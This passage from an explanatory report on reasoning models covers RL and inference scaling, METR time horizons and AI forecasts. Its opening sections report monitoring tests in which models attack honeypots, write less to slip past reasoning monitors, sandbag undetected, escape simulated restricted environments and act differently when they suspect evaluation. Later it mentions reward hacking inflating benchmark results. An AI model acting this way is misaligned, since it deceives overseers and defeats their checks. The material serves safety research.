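OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that a monitor should see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract misuse, because Astra rarely did so on its own. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed a substantial share of the attacks. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught every attack.

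| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Monitor that reads only the reasoning | Monitor that also sees actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a honeypot, after a mention of monitoring | Missed a substantial share | Caught all |
| Escape from a simulated restricted environment | Missed some, especially when Astra reasoned briefly | No successful evasion |
| Deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice questions, with instructions to hide this | Caught fewer than 11% | Caught almost none |
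| Deliberately poor work on coding tasks, with instructions to hide this | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

The last two rows are tests of sandbagging. Seeing a model's actions hardly helps to detect it, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. The monitor in the right-hand column, the first layer of OpenAI's general system, caught almost no sandbagging by Sol on the multiple-choice questions either. But a monitor that read only Sol's reasoning and looked specifically for sandbagging caught nearly all of it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag. This weakens other safety tests too, because developers measuring dangerous abilities need to know that a model is doing its best.

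Monitors did much better when a task was too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra secret mathematics problems to solve while it worked on software. Each problem normally required between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always detected the work. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent text. But the monitor was looking for irrelevant mathematics, which made detection easier than in real use. A model could also write down only the harmless parts of a plan, a possibility that Korbak and colleagues had already raised.

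Monitoring actions alone is also becoming less reliable. AISI asked models to break out of simulated restricted environments while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the environment with the weakest protections, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. AISI excluded the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so the model escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

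All these results come from tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about its cheating when a prompt asked it to be less monitorable. A model that behaves differently under evaluation could therefore distort the measurements developers use to decide how much to trust their monitors.

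### What developers and governments could do

Developers could start by publishing more measurements. OpenAI has committed to reporting controllability with each new frontier model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. draganover wants every leading laboratory to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then estimate how much the next base model will be able to do without writing out its reasoning before anyone deploys it. They can't easily collect the data themselves, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off. Even the reasoning that is written out can be hard for outsiders to see. OpenAI's interface gives users summaries of it, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing when AISI ran long simulated cyberattacks.

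Developers could also agree to limits on architecture. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a company might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. Fully latent reasoning is the obvious candidate, since it would remove the text altogether. A company that held back alone could fall behind its competitors, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has warned against a race into unmonitorability. Limits on architecture would preserve models' need to write during long tasks, but they wouldn't stop the ability to reason without a chain of thought from growing as ordinary pretraining improves.

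If models write less, monitors may have to read their internal activations. Boppana and colleagues' probe could often predict R1's answer from its activations long before it was clear from the text. But recognising an intention to deceive is much harder than predicting one of four answers, and researchers have few reliable examples of it to train on. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which most outside monitors of closed models don't have. OpenAI says it is investigating both activation monitoring and training that encourages informative reasoning. Anwar and colleagues have shown that such training can work on models they had deliberately damaged, but not yet on a model like Astra.

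The 2025 position paper, which Pachocki co-wrote, asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. European rules may make some of that reporting harder to avoid. Constantin writes that the EU's code of practice turns the request into a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. A filing gives the regulator information it might otherwise lack, but it can't make a model easier to monitor.

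Just before Astra's release, Pachocki also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, The Stack reported. Slower scaling would give researchers time to test replacements for chain-of-thought monitoring while models still have to write down their longest reasoning.

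## How does performance grow with more training and more thinking time?

A developer can improve a reasoning model's answers by using more compute for RL, which happens once, during training, or for inference, which happens every time the model answers. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart for each. Both showed accuracy on the AIME rising roughly in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by roughly the same factor.

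### What a logarithmic curve costs

A straight line on such a chart means

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ C

where C is the compute and b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford who also studies AI scaling, worked out that each chart covered about a hundredfold range. Over that range, longer thinking raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, and more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. So b was about 30 points for thinking and about half that for RL. With those slopes, a model that starts at 20% needs the following multiples of its original compute:

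| Accuracy (%) | If only thinking grows | If only RL grows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 | 3 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 100 |
| 65 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 80 | 100 | 10,000 |

The last 15 points take about 30 times as much additional thinking as the first 15. OpenAI's later chart for o3, the successor to o1, has a similar slope for RL training, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as training increases 10,000-fold.

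A company pays for RL only once but pays for thinking every time the model is used, so RL can be a better deal than this table suggests. Suppose a company has spent $1 million on RL and its users' thinking costs $10 million a year. It can gain 15 points by spending another $9 million on RL, or about $22 million more on thinking every year. If it had already spent $100 million on RL, the same gain would take another $900 million of RL. RL was therefore a bargain when companies had spent little on it, but it becomes less of one as training runs grow.

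The straight lines can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. They also come from one mathematics exam.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out that o1 beat GPT-4o without much more training compute. Ord argues that most of such gains came from longer answers. In one early comparison, reasoning training helped only a little at a fixed answer length, but it let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

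### Longer chains, votes and parallel agents

Developers can use inference compute for one long chain of thought or for many separate attempts. OpenAI tried both with o1. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked the best of 1,000 attempts.

Voting hardly helped on GPQA Diamond, where 64 attempts raised the score from 77.3% to 78.0%. GPQA questions have only four options, so wrong answers are less spread out than on the AIME, and a common mistake can more easily win the vote.

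Making many attempts helps most when a program can check them. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, but it would have averaged 156 if it had chosen them at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, without using any selection method.

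Separate attempts can run at the same time, so the user waits no longer than for one. But they can't build on each other's results the way later steps in a single chain build on earlier ones. Agents working in parallel can get around this by dividing up a task and combining the results, provided the task splits into parts that can be done independently.

### The s1 experiment

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make a model perform better when it thinks longer. They collected about 59,000 questions and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning for each. They selected 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

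The researchers controlled how long the model thought with a method called budget forcing. To stop it early, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning. To make it continue, they replaced that marker with the word "Wait" whenever the model produced it. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait" replaced the end marker, it recounted and found three.

| Model (32 billion parameters) | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 (%) |
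|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| s1, forced to continue | 1,000 | 56.7 |
| Distilled from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 |

The fine-tuning produced most of the gain. Forced thinking added less than 7 points, or two problems on a 30-problem exam, and accuracy leveled off by the sixth forced continuation. Forcing the model to continue too many times could also send it into a repetitive loop. Voting among up to 64 answers from the original Qwen model never matched s1's accuracy.

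In the experiment described earlier, a forced "Wait" lowered a base model's accuracy. It may have helped s1 because it was added only when the model was about to stop, and because s1 had learned from its training examples what to do next. Only 53.6% of those examples had a correct answer, so s1 seems to have learned mainly how to work through problems.

s1 copied the reasoning of a model that Google had already trained to reason, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning models are cheap to create from nothing. The later s1.1 models learned from R1's reasoning instead, and combine forced thinking with voting, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

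### Predicting the result of an RL run

Developers would like to know what a large RL run will achieve before they pay for it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this problem, nearly three times what R1's training took and on newer chips. They found that accuracy on problems kept out of training followed an S-shaped curve:

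R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the accuracy at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 2 for their best recipe, ScaleRL, which gives these values:

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the total gain (%) |
|---|---|
| ¼ | 6 |
| ½ | 20 |
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 4 | 94 |

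Each doubling from ½ to 2 adds 30% of the total gain, which looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and then the curve flattens. OpenAI's line for o1 could be the middle of such a curve, with a smaller B stretching it over a wider range.

To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model and predicted the rest. The results stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000. These forecasts are good, but they extend to only two or three times the GPU-hours used for fitting, far less than the 10,000-fold range in OpenAI's chart.

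The ceiling, A, depended on the training recipe. Computing the model's final layer more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, while repeated runs differed by only about 0.02. Allowing longer responses slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, which fits R1-Zero's jump when DeepSeek raised its length limit. The larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. A better recipe or a larger model may therefore still improve performance after a run levels off.

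Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to results on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that how reliable such forecasts were depended on the mix of training tasks and the subject tested.

Other papers study how to divide a compute budget. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for RL follow power laws in training compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of total compute to use for RL rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. R1's share was about 5%, which suggests that DeepSeek could have benefited from using more compute for RL, although R1 is a thousand times larger than any model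 in that study.

### When RL catches up with pretraining

RL used so little compute at first that developers could increase it quickly. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and released o3 four months later. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argued that this pace could last perhaps a year. Once RL used as much compute as the largest training runs, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

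Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL used 6 × 10²³ operations, while the largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶. That is a gap of about 170 times, or a little over two tenfold increases. At the pace from o1 to o3, RL compute would close it in about nine months. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 was about five times too high, but correcting it adds only three months.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may have reached that point sooner. Ord read one of its launch charts as suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining by July 2025. Scaling RL further then becomes much more expensive. Increasing RL tenfold raises the total training bill by about 9% when RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, but multiplies the bill by 5.5 when the two cost the same.

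Epoch AI said that slower growth in compute might not mean slower progress. Developers could run out of suitable problems, or they could keep improving their models through better data and algorithms. DeepSeek attributes V4.1-Flash's gains to better tasks, which fits the second possibility.

### One bit for thousands of tokens

Ord doubts that RL can do as much for AI as pretraining did. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he compares how much each method can teach a model with the same amount of computation. In pretraining, the model receives the correct answer after each token it predicts. Ord estimates that this provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of the run, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

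In RL with a success-or-failure reward, the model finds out only whether the whole attempt worked. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.81 when it is 25% and only 0.08 when it is 1%. An attempt at a hard mathematics problem can take more than 10,000 tokens, so the model receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent that writes a million tokens before anyone checks its work, the figure is at most a millionth of a bit.

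R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME required very little information from the accuracy reward. The model made about 5.3 million attempts, so the reward supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. Ord estimates that V3-Base's 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining supplied about 44 trillion bits.

So the number of bits is a poor guide to their usefulness. Ord acknowledges this, noting that much of pretraining goes into predicting details like the exact wording of a hasty internet comment, whereas success at a task nearly always matters. The R1-Zero figures also make sense if RL mostly selects among abilities the base model already has, since selecting takes much less information than learning from scratch. Developers can also give a model more feedback. A reward for partial success carries more than one bit, and DeepSeek's on-policy distillation gives the student model a signal at every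 token.

In October 2025 Ord concluded that RL was close to its practical limit. He estimated that another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL compute. Because he also thought the scaling of pretraining had stalled, he expected more of the progress to come from longer thinking, which makes every answer more expensive.

Events in 2026 count against the second half of this argument. GPT-6 Astra improved on problems it solves without written reasoning. Those gains can't come from longer answers, and probably come mostly from the faster progress in pretraining described earlier. The length of the software tasks that models can complete also grew faster in 2026 than in 2025. Ord may still be right that RL alone scales poorly, but pretraining had not stalled permanently.

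Developers can also use a model's long, compute-heavy solutions to train the next model, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1. The next model then may not need long thinking for every answer.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers claimed in *The Illusion of Thinking* to have found a different kind of limit (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, including R1, on four puzzles that they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

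On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and failed with nine. Near the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

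Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus. Its most damaging point concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had failed at an impossible task. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases. However, most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

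Lawsen also argued that models ran out of tokens, or cut their answers short to save them. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that most of the models had. But the models were making mistakes well before they ran out. A solution for nine disks takes only about 5,000 tokens, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

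Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though there were only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the method but, as Shojaee and colleagues replied, not that they could carry it out. The standard program is also probably in the models' training data.

A small, steady error rate explains much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it solves an n-disk puzzle of 2ⁿ − 1 moves with probability p^(2ⁿ − 1). To match R1's 18.2% on eight disks, p must be about 99.3%. The same p gives about 43% with seven disks and 3% with nine, because each extra disk roughly squares the success rate. Accuracy therefore drops sharply even though the model is no worse at any single move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeated the test with randomly labelled disks, to rule out memorised solutions,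 and found that the collapse fitted a build-up of small errors.

A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier in the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks than with 10. It also doesn't explain failure on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, which Shojaee and colleagues thought might be rare in training data.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the ability to carry out a plan. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then told them which words to look up and add to a running total. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

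H = ln s / ln p

With s at 50%, this is about 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 steps when p is 99.9%. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test makes the model reliable for ten times as many steps. Without a chain of thought, V3 couldn't complete four steps in one turn. R1 completed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. GPT-5 came out less than eight months after R1, so the limit was rising quickly.

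Parallel computation can improve performance further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides the Tower of Hanoi puzzle into single steps, assigns them to separate model calls and uses votes to catch errors. The system solved the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy still often collapsed, falling by more than half beyond some level of difficulty. They interpret a sudden drop as a sign of brittle rules of thumb, because they expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually. But by the formula above, the accuracy of any solver that makes occasional mistakes will drop suddenly when each extra disk doubles the work. The researchers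 also kept the token limit fixed as the puzzles grew.

Each model evidently has a limit beyond which it can't work reliably by itself, but the Apple experiments were a poor guide to the limits of later models. By September 2026, reasoning models were carrying out research projects, which take far more planning than a nine-disk puzzle.

### Beyond mathematics and code

Ord expects RL to make models very good at the tasks developers train them on, with less spillover into other subjects than pretraining produced. The first reasoning models gave this some support. OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points on GPQA Diamond's physics questions, 25 on chemistry and only 8 on biology. People strongly preferred an early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. But OpenAI didn't disclose o1's training tasks, so the physics gain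 may have come from training on physics.

Cheng and colleagues used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't raise its scores on every task. Supervised fine-tuning usually caused more forgetting than RL, though the fine-tuned Qwen model scored higher on GPQA Diamond than the versions trained with RL.

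They explain these results by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. For a question x, the chance of a right answer is

R(x) = Σ π(z | x) · R(x, z)

summed over the strategies z that can work, where π(z | x) is how often the model chooses strategy z and R(x, z) is how often it then succeeds. Suppose a model chooses algebra half the time and exhaustive search the other half, and mathematics training raises the share of algebra to 90%. On a puzzle that only search can solve, its chance of choosing a workable strategy falls from 50% to 10%, even if it is as good at searching as before.

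Qwen's responses fit this account. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the base model. On BoxNet, a task outside mathematics that the base model rarely solved, mathematics training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1 on the same task fell. Reasoning skills can therefore carry over to other kinds of task, but developers have to test each model and task to know whether they have.

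Developers could also train models directly on writing, advice and other work without checkable answers if they had a reward that stayed reliable during long training. Khatri and colleagues ran RL on mathematics for 7,400 steps, and accuracy followed the predicted curve. R1's learned preference rewards, by contrast, were safe to use only briefly. RL on work without checkable answers could continue for much longer if the rubric-based judging in DeepSeek's V4 models is as robust as the company reports. However, a rising score from a model's own judgements is weaker evidence of progress than a rising share of correct answers.

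## Did reasoning models make AI progress harder to forecast and regulate?

Until 2024, most forecasts of AI progress extrapolated the growth of pretraining, and the first rules for advanced models relied on the same trend. With reasoning models, developers could also improve a model through RL and longer thinking. Progress sped up at about the time these models appeared, but researchers disagree about how much of the speed-up they caused.

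### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of the trend is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR hires skilled professionals and times them on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, speeding up a Python program by moving work to a graphics chip, takes a specialist about eight hours. METR then runs a model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate. If a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, its horizon is one hour.

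That model can't necessarily replace an hour of an employee's work. The tasks are self-contained, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours.

If the horizon doubles every T months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/T)

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) instead reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

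The pace had picked up earlier. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated separate doubling times for 2024 and early 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a margin of error of 104 to 158 days for the doubling time in METR's later fit to all models since 2023. METR (2026) kept the long-run doubling time at 196 days when it revised its tasks that January.

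| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| 2023 to autumn 2026 | about 129 days | 7.1-fold |
| November 2026 estimate | about 110 days | 10-fold |

### How far to trust the horizon

Some of the early speed-up in AI time horizons may come from using human time to measure task difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR originally estimated a horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4 and about 40 for o1, so the models released between them were moving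 through this easier range. The easier range can't explain the pace since o1, because difficulty rises steadily again above 30 minutes.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Reward hacking also inflates the horizons. Metavert notes that when METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% illegitimate.

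A bigger worry is that the tasks resemble those developers use for RL, because a program can usually check the answers to both. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. In November, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

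Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with those from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. Naam goes too far in calling the charts wrong, since METR never claimed to measure messy work inside a company. But it is a mistake, as Naam describes, to read a 27-hour horizon as three days of ordinary office work.

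### A second measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, using the same kind of statistical model of ability and difficulty as CAISI's rating of DeepSeek V4 Pro. When models max out an old benchmark, harder ones can extend the scale, as long as some models have been tested on both.

The index's rate of increase also roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, and Epoch AI put it at about 14 points a year from then until September 2026. Two other measures that Epoch AI examined sped up at around the same time, but a fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, didn't. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the settings that developers have concentrated on in RL, so the result is slight evidence that RL caused the speed-up elsewhere. Epoch AI cautions that heavier RL, longer reasoning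 and more inference compute all arrived within a few months, so timing alone can't separate their effects.

### What caused the speed-up?

A comparison of two OpenAI models gives better evidence of RL's effect. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to RL. The 22-point difference is about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year.

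OpenAI's full record supports the same conclusion for the years up to 2025. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the loss of 13 base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, including the shift to reasoning models.

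In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to data on pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. Pretraining loss measures the base model before RL begins, so RL can't explain all of the progress in 2026.

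The sample of code is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This change could distort the early part of the curve, but it can't easily explain a break in 2026.

Even if the break is real, it may be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years' worth of ordinary research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up and should flatten again.

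The lack of a matching break in the capabilities index is also odd. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model's score depends on both its base and how much it gains from longer output, so the two measures needn't move together.

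A third explanation is that AI now speeds up AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. Readers can't check the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

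Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's finding would require. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute. To double the overall pace, they would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and a simple model treats the two inputs as equally important:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

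With experiment compute unchanged, labour must rise by the square of the increase in output, so doubling or tripling output takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly guesses that AI would have to speed up researchers about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a twelvefold speedup, but such self-reports can be wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

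The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may have started large-scale RL later than OpenAI. The 2024 break in the index came from OpenAI's models alone, and Anthropic's models had a break of about the same size in late 2025. Neither company sped up twice, as one might expect if RL had doubled the pace and AI assistance had then doubled it again.

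On the public evidence, RL is the best explanation for the speed-up that began in 2024. The evidence for 2026 is more mixed, and the explanations overlap because AI can help researchers find better methods for both pretraining and RL. nostalgebraist's argument fits the public scores at least as well as METR's, but METR saw data that nostalgebraist didn't.

### How the forecasts did

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the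 companies reached $100 billion in July.

Todd expected faster progress than most but made a larger error on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. He predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

Benchmark scores exaggerate errors in timing, so Todd could have missed by 62 points without misunderstanding the technology. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem triple every four months. If it starts with a score of 32%, its odds are 0.47 to 1. A year later they are 27 times as high, or 12.7 to 1, which is a score of 93%. A forecaster who knew the exact shape of this curve but placed it one year too late would have missed by about as much as Todd did.

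Forecasts of time horizons have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt thought much larger RL runs might bring an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. RL seems to have made the trend steeper without producing the sudden jump he had considered possible.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's tasks could by then barely distinguish between strong models, and the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so the two numbers aren't really comparable.

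### Why a smooth curve doesn't give a date

Governments and safety teams mostly want to know when a model will first be able to do something dangerous. Even a reliable curve does little to predict that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said of OpenAI's loss data that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Time horizons have the same problem. Suppose a dangerous project would take an expert 200 hours. Models with a 27-hour horizon would need about 2.9 more doublings to reach that length, which would take about 10 months at the current pace and 20 months at the old one. If the horizon estimate is off by a factor of 2.3, the faster date moves by about four months in either direction. If the project resembles messy real work and Naam's factor of 33 applies, models need five further doublings, or another 18 months. So even with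 the doubling time fixed at 3.6 months, the date could be six months or more than two years away.

A 50% success rate may also be the wrong test. An attacker who succeeds 10% of the time and can try 20 times without getting caught has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

This uncertainty affects experts who follow the field full-time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report on Anthropic, the most bullish of its forecasters gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Afterwards, all the forecasters expected it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They could revise a date by a year or more in a few days because the report described the inside of one company, which outsiders could not see before.

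### What R1 did to compute thresholds

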